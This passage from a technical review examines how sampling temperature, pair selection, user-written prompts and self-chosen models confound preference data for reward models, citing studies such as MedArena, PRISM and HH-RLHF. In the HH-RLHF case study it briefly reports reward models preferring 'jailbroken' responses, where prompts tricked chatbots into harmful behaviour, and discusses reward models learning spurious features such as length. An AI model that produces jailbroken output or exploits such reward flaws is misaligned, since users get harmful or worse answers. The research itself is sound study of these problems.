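| Synonym | 7% | 20% | 28% |
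| Wrong word | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that two draws differ | 17% | 46% | 61% |
| Chance of a wrong word in ten such choices | 17% | 65% | 89% |

A higher temperature adds both harmless variety and mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate over a long response. Its effect on length is harder to predict. A response ends when the model samples an end marker, which is a token like any other. A higher temperature makes the model less likely to stop where the end marker is the most likely token, and more likely to stop where it is far less likely than the alternatives.

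Many developers also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. A 90% threshold would remove the wrong word at temperature 1, where the other two words reach 90% together, but keep it at temperature 2, where they reach only 80%. A dataset that records the temperature but not the threshold therefore doesn't fully describe how its responses were sampled.

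### When temperature can be ignored

When both responses come from the same generator at the same temperature, and that temperature doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt, temperature can't predict which one wins, because both are drawn from the same distribution. It can still make two features of a response correlate. If some high-temperature responses become incoherent and long, labellers will reject them for being incoherent, and a reward model may learn to penalize length.

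Using different temperatures for the two responses is riskier. Suppose a developer always records a response drawn at a low temperature $T_+$ as chosen and one drawn at a high temperature $T_-$ as rejected. For a response of one token, the log-ratio theorem of Pukdee and colleagues gives the learned score as

$$\log\frac{p_i(T_+)}{p_i(T_-)} = \Big(\frac{1}{T_+}-\frac{1}{T_-}\Big)\log p_i + \text{constant}.$$

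The reward model learns how predictable the text is to the generator. With temperatures of 0.5 and 2 in the example above, the usual word scores 1.88 points more than its synonym, and the synonym scores 1.04 points more than the wrong word. The reward model therefore penalizes using the harmless synonym more than it penalizes replacing that synonym with a mistake. In longer responses, the constant becomes a term that depends on how uncertain the generator was at each step.

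Asking people to judge the same pairs would remove the penalty on the synonym, provided the reward model could detect the wrong word. A reward model that often missed mistakes might still rely on predictability instead. The same could happen when a judge picks from responses sampled at different temperatures. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes one such variant, which draws two responses at temperature 1 and two at 0.5, then ranks all four with a reward model.

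The same sampling temperature can affect some generators in a pool much more than others. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compares 13 models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3. At 1.3, six of them scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while the other seven lost at most 10. In a pool sampled at 1.3, the style of those six models would therefore become associated with wrong answers, even if the same models would have competed well at 0.7.

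A developer might also use a low temperature for code and a high one for stories. The two responses to each prompt would still share a temperature, but responses within a coding pair would differ less than those within a story pair. If labellers then disagreed more about code, the developer couldn't tell whether people have weaker preferences about code or the labellers had seen more similar responses. Even at a fixed temperature, responses can vary more for some kinds of prompt than others. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that responses to creative-writing prompts differed in meaning more than three times as much as responses to algebra problems, averaged over 13 models.

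Letting users set the temperature can violate ignorability. People who enjoy surprising prose may choose a high setting and rate surprising replies higher. Recording the setting would let an analyst compare people who chose the same one, but people who chose low settings would rarely see surprising replies.

### Measured effects on the responses

How much temperature affects correctness depends heavily on the model and the range of temperatures. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions with four recent open models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. The share of fully correct answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. Training may explain some of this stability. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025), a small Qwen 2.5 model did worse on easy mathematics problems and slightly better on hard ones at higher temperatures.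 After reinforcement learning, temperature made little difference.

The best temperature also depends on the number of responses. On mathematics problems, Jin and colleagues found that a single response was more likely to be correct at a low temperature, but a batch of more than ten was more likely to contain a correct answer at a high temperature. A developer who needs one good response to pair with a bad one may therefore want a higher temperature than one who shows labellers the first two responses.

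Coherence depends on the cutoff rule as well as the temperature. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that scores collapsed on every task at temperature 1.5 when the models sampled from all tokens or from a fixed number of the most likely ones. Two newer cutoff rules kept the scores nearly flat.

How much responses differ can depend more on the choice of generator than on temperature. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also reports that lowering the temperature of base models from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the difference in meaning between their responses by 11%, while supervised training on reasoning examples reduced it by 62%. The comparison probably understates the effect of temperature, because the top-p threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.95 at the same time, which allowed more low-probability tokens.

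Few studies measure response length at different temperatures. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) does, but for answers about ideological discourse that draw on retrieved documents. There is little published evidence on how temperature affects length in ordinary preference data, even though any developer who has the responses can count their tokens.

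### Temperature in preference training

Wang and colleagues, who devised InCo-DPO, measured how temperature affects the pairs. Gemma-2-9B-it wrote five responses after four opening tokens from the stronger model, and ArmoRM again picked the best and the worst. The last column gives the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a reference model.

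| Temperature | Average reward | Reward margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1498 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.1498 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.1498 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.1497 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |

Within this range, a higher temperature widened the reward margin between the chosen and rejected responses by 9% and hardly changed the average ArmoRM reward. The spread in quality can't keep growing without lowering the average, though. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), raising the temperature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.7 to 2 and 3 lowered its rewards.

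The peak in win rate at 0.7 is weak evidence for an ideal temperature. If each of the 805 prompts counted as a simple win or loss, a win rate near 70% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, almost as large as the 1.8-point spread in the table. Wang and colleagues' main comparison also used different temperatures for the two methods, 0.6 for responses with borrowed openings and 0.8 for those that Gemma-2 wrote alone. The borrowed openings led by 3.5 points in that comparison and by 2.2 points when both methods used 0.8, so they still seem to help.

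Jin and colleagues varied how hard the rejected response is to tell from the chosen one. They trained a mathematics model on pairs with a correct answer as the chosen response and tried four kinds of rejected response, from easiest to hardest to tell apart: an unrelated text, an answer to a similar problem, a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, and a wrong answer sampled at a lower one. The trained model improved with each step. In a second experiment, with general prompts, lowering the temperature improved performance at first but reduced it once the responses became too similar. The best temperature also varied by model. In a search from 0.8 to 1.2, they chose 1.0 for one version of Mistral 7B and 0.8 for another.

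Their explanation is that hard pairs teach finer distinctions. A high temperature may also produce odd wording that distinguishes the rejected response, so a model can learn to avoid that wording instead of the mathematical error. Comparing wrong and correct answers drawn at the same set of temperatures would help separate the two explanations.

These experiments measured the language model trained on the pairs, not a separate reward model. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) tests existing reward models but doesn't train new ones on pairs from different temperatures. Across 200 questions with 16 responses each, higher temperatures produced a wider variety of rare wrong answers. The reward models had trouble distinguishing these from correct answers, so they picked the right answer less often. Raising the temperature can therefore add labelling errors as well as variety if a reward model picks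 the pairs.

### How a picking rule changes the evidence

Zadrozny's result lets a developer ignore how pairs were picked if the picking rule uses only recorded information that the reward model also receives. One such rule sends a pair to labellers only if an older reward model gives the two texts similar scores. The result doesn't cover rules that use the label.

Even a rule that doesn't use the label can create a spurious feature for a reward model that misses part of the text. Suppose a scorer gives one point for a correct answer and one for a long answer. Labellers again judge only correctness and choose at random when the answers tie on it. Length and correctness are unrelated in the original responses. The table shows what happens when the developer keeps only pairs with a particular gap in score.

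| Gap in score | Kept pairs that differ in length | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short correct answer against long wrong one | 0% |
| 1 | Two correct or two wrong answers | 50% |
| 2 | Long correct answer against short wrong one | 100% |

The labellers are accurate throughout, but a reward model whose only input is length would learn to score short answers higher from the close pairs and long answers higher from the wide ones. Adding correctness as an input wouldn't fix this for gaps of 0 or 2, because every such pair that differs in one feature also differs in the other. Pairs with a gap of 1 separate the two features. A real scorer's ratings depend on many more features than this one's, so a moderate gap won't generally isolate any of them.

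Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, compared score gaps of many sizes between paired responses. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they drew 200 responses at temperature 0.8 and scored them with ArmoRM. They took the lowest-scoring response, the highest-scoring response, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. These seven positions make 21 possible pairs. They built a dataset for each pair of positions and trained four models on each dataset.

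Training usually worked best when the rejected response was the one at $\mu-2\sigma$, rather than the lowest, and the chosen response was at or near the top. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points higher than the usual method of pairing the best response with the worst. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ gave only 34.6%. None of the 84 trained models did worse than the model it started from.

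The usual rule performed worse as the batches grew. With 400 responses per prompt, it gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 42.0%, compared with the 48.2% another group had reported with five. Pairing the best of all 400 with the worst of only five gave 49.1%. Xiao and colleagues treat the worst of five as an approximation of $\mu-2\sigma$, but if scores are normally distributed, it lies only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean on average. Avoiding the lowest-scoring response may therefore matter more than choosing one at an exact point in the score distribution.

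Best-against-worst pairs also produced the lowest training loss, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be a refusal or garbled text, which a model can reject without learning much about good answers. In a further test, choosing the rejected response at $\mu-3\sigma$ or $\mu-4\sigma$ did no better than choosing the lowest response. This adds little, because the response closest to $\mu-4\sigma$ among 200 will usually be the lowest anyway.

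*AIR* (2025) also found that moderate gaps worked best. It used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score the responses, then compared equally large groups of pairs whose scores differed by 1, by 2 or 3, and by at least 4. Training on the middle group gave an average benchmark score 1.3 points higher than training on the small gaps and 5.4 points higher than training on the large ones. Both studies measured only the language models trained on the pairs, and in both the scorer's preferences determined both the labels and the gaps.

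### Selecting pairs with a small reward gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, tested a selection rule on both reward models and language models. They took a language model that had already had preference training, used its DPO score $r$ to compute

$$\Delta = r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l),$$

and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. The argument for small gaps is that such pairs have more influence on training. The weight on a pair in the gradient of the loss is $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and 0.018 when it is 4. However, the gaps came from a different model from the one in training, which might find other pairs difficult.

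The first three columns of results show a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The last three show a language model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Reward model: selected 10% | Random 10% | All data | Language model: selected 10% | Random 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
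| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat random ones every time, but discarding the rest can help the language model and hurt the reward model. On Skywork, training on only the selected pairs instead of all the data improved the language model by 2.4 points and made the reward model 2.2 points worse. Most of the harm was in reasoning, where the reward model's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.4%, below the 63.4% it reached with a random tenth of the data.

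The rule also depends on the label, because $\Delta$ subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. Suppose the selecting model scores $y$ two points above $y'$, and the developer keeps pairs with a gap of at most 1. The developer then drops the pair if a labeller chooses $y$, which makes the gap 2, but keeps it if the labeller chooses $y'$, which makes the gap −2. Even if 80% of people prefer $y$, every label kept for this pair will favour $y'$.

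If the selecting model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, the smallest 10% of gaps will contain only disagreements. The good results suggest that the model disagreed with fewer labels than that, or that the labels were often right where it disagreed. Ranking pairs by the absolute size of the gap would remove the dependence on the label. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) uses the absolute difference in average log-probability per token under a reference model, though it keeps pairs with large gaps instead of small ones. Its selected pairs could still over-represent contrasts between familiar and unfamiliar wording, since those are what the reference model's probabilities measure.

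The selected responses in the Skywork data were also about 7% longer than average. To check whether length explained the benefit of selection, Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the longest 10% of pairs. It scored 73.0%, a gain over random pairs only about a quarter as large as the gain from the selected pairs. Two other selecting models gave similar results to the first, but all three could share a bias. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the selected data may inherit the selecting model's flaws.

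### Choosing which pairs to label next

Active selection avoids the problem of the pair's own label, because the algorithm picks a pair before anyone judges it. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose asking about the pairs whose winner is still in doubt. If the current estimate of a pair's score gap is $g$, with a margin of error $D$, their greedy method picks the pair with the largest value of

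$$D - |g|.$$

A pair with an estimated gap of 3 and a margin of error of 2 scores −1, because its winner is already clear. A pair with a gap of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5 scores 0.3, so it comes first even though its gap is more precisely known. Plain uncertainty sampling selects pairs only for small $|g|$, while several older methods select only for large $D$.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on HH-RLHF by training a linear reward model on fixed representations from Gemma 2. Over 50 runs, the greedy method's reward model predicted held-out labels more accurately than those of five alternatives, including random selection. They also used each method's reward model to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the greedy method's picks higher on average, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

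Active selection uses earlier labels to choose each pair, but those labels are recorded, so it can belong to the wider class of ignorable mechanisms that Ding and Li describe. However, the usual margins of error are calculated as if earlier labels played no part in selecting the pairs. A more theoretical version of Zhao and Jun's algorithm avoids this problem by collecting a new label for every selected pair at the end and fitting the final reward model to those labels alone. The greedy method skips this step, so its accuracy on HH-RLHF doesn't come with the same guarantee.

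Concentrating on near-ties can also leave gaps in coverage. Zhao and Jun simulated 60 pairs with clear winners and 40 near-ties that all varied along one shared direction besides quality. Plain uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the near-ties and gathered little information about the other directions. Even after 20,000 labels, it had confidently identified the winner in far fewer pairs than the other methods, including random selection.

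## When users write the prompts or choose the model

In many preference datasets, the person who judges the responses also wrote the prompt and may have chosen the model that answered it. Whatever led them to ask the question or favour the model can also influence their judgement, which violates ignorability. Ignorability usually holds when a developer chooses the generators, temperature and pairs, because those choices don't usually depend on the labeller's tastes.

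### From a person's aims to the prompt and the label

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use medical experts as their example of confounding, because experts prefer technical answers and also tend to ask the niche questions that draw them out. Their causal graph shows the two routes. Write $C$ for the labeller's aims and background, and $R$ and $R'$ for the scores the labeller privately gives the two responses. An arrow means that one variable influences another:

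$$C \to X, \qquad X \to (Y,Y'), \qquad (C,X,Y,Y') \to (R,R') \to L.$$

The prompt and responses influence the label through the private scores, which is the effect a reward model should learn. But $C$ influences both the prompt and the scores, so it creates another association between texts and labels. Assigning prompts randomly removes the arrow from $C$ to $X$. People still disagree because $C$ still affects their scores, but $C$ no longer predicts which prompts they see.

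A reward model trained on prompts that the raters wrote themselves learns how the people who write a given prompt judge the answers. This may be enough if a chatbot's future users resemble its past ones. Problems arise when the developer needs to know how one group would judge responses to another group's prompts, or when different people start asking the same questions.

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart to the medical example. On the platform, clinicians type their own questions and compare responses from two randomly chosen models. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences among 12 models. Choosing models at random keeps clinicians' tastes from biasing the comparison between models, because clinicians who like detail are no more likely to see one model than another. Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of these preferences, citing depth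 and detail in about a third and accuracy in about a fifth. Only clinicians took part, so the data can't show whether they like detail more than other people do or whether clinical questions need more of it.

The link between prompts and people's backgrounds is easier to measure. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries write prompts and rate responses from 21 models. They sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tried to predict each topic from the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth, along with the type of conversation. Some of these characteristics were significantly related to topic, but every topic included prompts from people of diverse backgrounds. However, demographics are a poor substitute for aims, because two people of the same age and religion may want quite different things from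 a chatbot.

### A case study with two objectives

In HH-RLHF, the labeller's task, either seeking help or red-teaming, determined both the kind of prompt they wrote and the standard by which they judged responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) found that reward models trained on data from both tasks scored responses differently depending on the prompt, for harmlessness if the prompt was harmful and for helpfulness otherwise.

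To break the link, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When they gave GPT-3.5 the original objective instead, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these added labels to control the strength of the confounding. They defined

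$$\rho = P(\text{type}(X) = C),$$

where $C$ is now the labeller's objective and $\text{type}(X)$ is the subset that the prompt came from. At $\rho=1$, every prompt matches the labeller's objective, as in the original data. At $\rho=0.5$, the two are unrelated. They built six training sets of 30,000 pairs, each with equal numbers of labels for the two objectives, and trained three kinds of reward model on fixed text representations from Llama-3-8B. Every model received the objective but not the prompt's type.

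- The Base model adds the objective to the text representation and passes both through a single network.
- The Multihead model first extracts features from the text alone, then scores them with a separate output for each objective. The features of a text therefore stay the same whichever objective applies.
- The Adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from those features, and trains the feature extractor to make the guess fail. The aim is to remove traces of the prompt's type that merely coincide with the objective.

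If $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the guessing network's loss, the Adversarial model solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathcal{L}_R(\theta,w) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta,\phi).$$

The parameters $\phi$ belong to the guessing network, $\theta$ to the feature extractor and $w$ to the two outputs. The constant $\lambda$, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much the guessing network matters. The table gives accuracy on new pairs, averaged over five runs.

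| ρ | Mismatched: Base | Mismatched: Multihead | Mismatched: Adversarial | Matched: Base | Matched: Multihead | Matched: Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
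| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |

At $\rho=1$, all three models fall below 55% on mismatched pairs, not far above guessing, and the Adversarial model does worst. The training data contain no helpfulness labels for responses to harmful prompts, and a better architecture can't make up for that.

A small amount of overlap helps a lot if the model can use it. At $\rho=0.9$, about 3,000 of the 30,000 training pairs are mismatched. The Adversarial model gains 5.4 points from them, more than half of what it gains by $\rho=0.5$. The Base model gains only one point. It fits 74% of the mismatched pairs in its training data but only 56% of new ones, so it seems to have memorised many of the training pairs. Mixing the objectives slightly reduces performance on matched pairs, because fewer of them remain in a training set of fixed size. The Adversarial model loses 2.1 points on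 them between $\rho=1$ and $\rho=0.5$.

The adversarial method also risks discarding legitimate reasons for a preference, because its features conceal the type of prompt. For example, a refusal is a good reply to a request for help with a burglary but a bad reply to a request for a recipe, and the features may not preserve that distinction.

The synthetic labels make the recovery harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched pairs and people labelled the matched ones, so the two halves of the table differ in who judged the pairs as well as in objective. Some of the improvement at lower $\rho$ could come from learning GPT-3.5's habits. Many mismatched pairs may also lack a meaningful answer. For example, neither of two ordinary replies about cooking pasta is more harmful. This could explain why the Adversarial model still does 2.6 points worse on mismatched pairs at $\rho=0.5$, where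 there is no confounding.

A more basic limit is that the reward models were given each labeller's objective, which real datasets seldom record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from background information and past behaviour. Clinicians gave reasons for about 10% of their MedArena preferences when explanations were optional. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports written explanations for 44% of the annotations in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

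Assigning prompts at random doesn't remove the need to know the objective. After Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled their data, the prompt no longer indicated which objective applied. They then trained a standard reward model on labels for both objectives without revealing which was which, so a single score had to fit two conflicting standards. They tested the model on 187 pairs, each with a safe response and a "jailbroken" one, in which a prompt had tricked a chatbot into harmful behaviour. The model preferred the jailbroken response in 25% of pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness labels.

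### Users who choose the model

Many services let people choose their model, and keep logs of the ratings. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) examines when these logs can be used to determine how good each model is. An invented example shows why the raw average ratings may mislead. Half of a service's users are hurried and half are thorough. One model always writes short summaries and the other always writes long ones. Each group picks its favourite model 90% of the time.

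| Average rating | Concise model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| From hurried users | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| From thorough users | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| If everyone used the model | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| In the logs | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The concise model would get higher ratings than the detailed model if everyone used both, but the detailed model has much higher ratings in the logs because nine in ten of its users are thorough. Comparing ratings of the same text wouldn't correct this bias. A reward model trained on the logs would learn a score of 0.84 for long summaries, although the average user would give them 0.60.

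In the causal graph of Jin and Syrgkanis, a hidden user state $U$ influences the chosen model $A$. The model and the context $X$, which includes the prompt and anything else the model receives, determine the output $M$. The rating $Y$ depends on the context, the output and the user state. $U$ doesn't influence the output once the context and model are fixed, and the choice of model affects the rating only through the output.

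They combine three sources of data: the logs, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that replays models on stored contexts. From the experiment, an analyst estimates the average rating of each output in each context:

$$r^\star(x,m) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x,\; M=m,\; \text{experiment}].$$

Their theorem states that the average rating model $a$ would receive in context $x$, if everyone used it, is

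$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[r^\star(x,M)\big],$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the distribution of outputs in the simulator. Averaging $q(x,a)$ over contexts gives the model's overall value. The result needs five assumptions.

1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. Replay reproduces the outputs the model would have given in use, and the experiment could have produced all of those outputs too.
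3. A given user in a given context would rate a given output the same way in the logs, in the experiment and after any change of model.
4. The hidden user state doesn't affect the output once the context and model are fixed.
5. The contexts in the experiment have the same distribution as those for which the analyst wants an answer.

Under assumptions 1 and 4, the people who see a particular output in the experiment are a fair sample of everyone with that context, so self-selection does not bias their average rating. Assumption 3 lets the analyst apply that average to a world in which everyone uses the same model. Replay shows how often the model would produce each output. In the example, the experiment would give average ratings of 0.65 for short summaries and 0.60 for long ones. If replay showed that a third model in the experiment writes short summaries 80% of the time, its value would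 be $0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.64$.

This calculation doesn't use the logs, so identification doesn't require them. Replay mostly reduces the amount of data needed. Because assignment is random, the average rating of each model in the experiment is already an unbiased estimate of its value. But replay lets one rating inform the estimate for every model that might write a similar text, which matters when the experiment is small.

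### What the logs can still add

Even biased logs can reduce random error. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating $r^\star$. Their summarisation test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarisers, with one stored summary for each article and summariser. A language model scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of user weighted these qualities differently. They also simulated the logs and the experiment by resampling the stored summaries.

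The test measured regret, the reward lost by following a method's recommendation instead of using the best summariser for each article. The last column shows how much each method's regret exceeded the best method's, averaged over 48 settings.

| Method | Use of the logs | Use of the experiment | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools their ratings with the experiment's | Fits the ratings and sets the weight on the logs | 2.04 | 4.8% |
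| OBS-Only | Fits the ratings | None | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | Fits the ratings | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Provides a first prediction | Corrects the prediction | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Provides a first prediction and helps correct it | Sets the weight on the logs in the correction | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of the texts | Fits ratings to that description | 5.62 | 77.6% |

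CVCI did best overall, but its advantage depended on having few randomised ratings. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, its regret was 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for EXP-Only. With 200 randomised ratings, EXP-Only was slightly ahead, at 0.0121. Differences of this size need caution, because EXP-Only's regret at 20 randomised ratings fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 in the runs with 20,000 logged ratings, even though it ignores the logs. That change is presumably due to chance, and it is nearly as large as CVCI's lead.

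OBS-Only came second even though it used only confounded data. The simulated self-selection therefore seems to have had little effect on which summariser looked best, perhaps because the four types of user largely agreed. A second version of the reward made each type care almost only about its favourite quality and gave little credit to summaries that weren't excellent by that standard. With this reward, EXP-Only had a lower average regret than CVCI (0.038 compared with 0.042). This is consistent with logs becoming less useful as users' tastes diverge, although the new reward was also harder for every method to predict.

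In a more artificial test with a known reward function, the best method again depended on the amount of randomised data. With 20,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, CVCI had the lowest regret at all six strengths of confounding. With 100 randomised ratings, EXP-Only had the lowest regret at five of the six.

The coding test used real software issues, with one stored patch from each coding agent, and scored patches on whether they fixed the problem and on qualities such as size and focus. Representation-EXP, the worst method for summaries, did best when the reward was just the sum of those other qualities. Once fixing the problem had more than about a quarter of its maximum weight, methods that relied more on the logged ratings overtook it. The compact description kept information about a patch's size and focus but little about whether it worked. Most leads were tiny, with the best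 two methods less than 0.0015 apart in 20 of the 25 settings.

No method performs best in every setting, and a developer can't tell from the logs alone which one will perform best in theirs. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any choice with a live randomised test. Their data consist of ratings of single outputs. In a preference dataset, $M$ would have to be the pair of responses, so the experiment would have to cover a much larger range of possible outputs.

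### Conversations and memory

Assumption 4 usually fails once a conversation continues past the first answer. A user's second message depends on the first answer and on things the service never observes, such as what the user already knows. If $M$ is the whole conversation, it depends partly on that hidden user state. Replaying the opening prompt with another model can't show what that user would have asked next.

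In the about 20% of MedArena conversations that had more than one turn, the clinician's preference covered the whole exchange. An analyst could instead treat each turn as a separate context and store everything said so far. Replaying that history could show how another model would answer the latest message, but not how it would have handled the conversation from the start.

PRISM has a related problem, even though its participants didn't pick a model by name. They rated up to four models' responses to their opening prompt, and the highest-rated model then wrote both responses at every later turn. People who like brief answers would therefore tend to judge later pairs written by a terse model. Kirk and colleagues kept the opening ratings, so an analyst can take this selection into account, but standard reward-model training doesn't use them.

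In HH-RLHF, workers picked the more helpful reply in one kind of conversation, which moved it in a beneficial direction, and the more harmful reply in the other, which moved it in a harmful direction. Bai and colleagues believe this divergence made it difficult to train models that were both helpful and harmless. They recommend that others collect harmlessness data in which users mostly continue with the better response.

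Memory can break the assumption within a single turn. If a service tailors its answers to what it remembers about a user, the stored context has to include those memories. Otherwise, replay will produce answers that aren't tailored to that user. Assumption 3 can also fail if users see the model's name and give higher ratings to a brand they like.

### Asking people to judge other people's questions

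Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population the gold standard. Zhang and colleagues came close to this in a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60 and chose among four responses to each. Because the prompts were assigned at random, differences between groups of participants can't come from differences in what they would have asked. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement over values within every country.

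However, random prompts don't guarantee informative responses. When 21 language models each wrote four independent responses to each of these prompts, on average only 15% of a model's sets included a response that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values together raised this to 60%. Without that step, choosing prompts at random would satisfy ignorability but leave most labellers unable to express a preference for tradition.

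The main drawback of assigning prompts at random is that people judge answers to questions they never had. Someone who is grieving and someone imagining grief may want different replies to "I'm struggling with a loss". In potential-outcomes terms, the same prompt and response pair then have two hidden versions, one for the person who asked and one for a bystander. Random assignment identifies the bystander's preference. If a developer wants to predict the asker's preference, random assignment replaces a failure of ignorability with a failure of consistency.

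Expertise raises a similar difficulty. One MedArena clinician noticed that a model had invented a feature in an image of diseased brain tissue, an error few other people could have caught. If questions were assigned at random and 1% of labellers were doctors, it would take about 10,000 labels on clinical questions to collect 100 from doctors. Most of the rest would come from people judging the tone and layout of answers they couldn't check. Randomly assigning the questions among doctors alone would avoid this, but it wouldn't show what patients want from the same answers.

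Less drastic designs still let people ask their own questions. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial, so everyone contributed to all three types. A developer could also have each person judge responses to a few prompts written by others, since even a small overlap helped the Adversarial model in the HH-RLHF case study.

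## Length, style and correctness in released datasets

After developers release a preference dataset, other researchers can look for spurious features by auditing the dataset or rewriting its responses. In an audit, they count how often a feature, such as length or a bulleted list, goes with the chosen response. In a rewriting test, they change the feature in a response, try to keep everything else the same, and check whether people or reward models change their verdicts. Audits can use only the pairs that the dataset's assignment produced, whereas rewriting creates pairs in which the feature varies more or less on its own. For some features, the two methods give opposite results.

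### How often the longer response wins

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal et al., 2023) examined response length in three datasets popular at the time. WebGPT holds human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack's preferences come from upvotes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote the two responses under different instructions, one of which might ask for an unhelpful answer. The instructions determined the label.

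They trained a reward model on each dataset, then drew eight responses to each test prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward. They also trained on balanced versions of the datasets. To balance a dataset, they grouped pairs into 10-token bands by difference in length and dropped pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one in each band.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
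|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of reward with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

WebGPT had the smallest imbalance but produced the reward model whose scores were most strongly related to length. When Singhal and colleagues used that model for reinforcement learning, only 2% of the rise in reward came from better scores among responses of similar length. A small imbalance in an audit therefore does not guarantee a small bias in the reward model.

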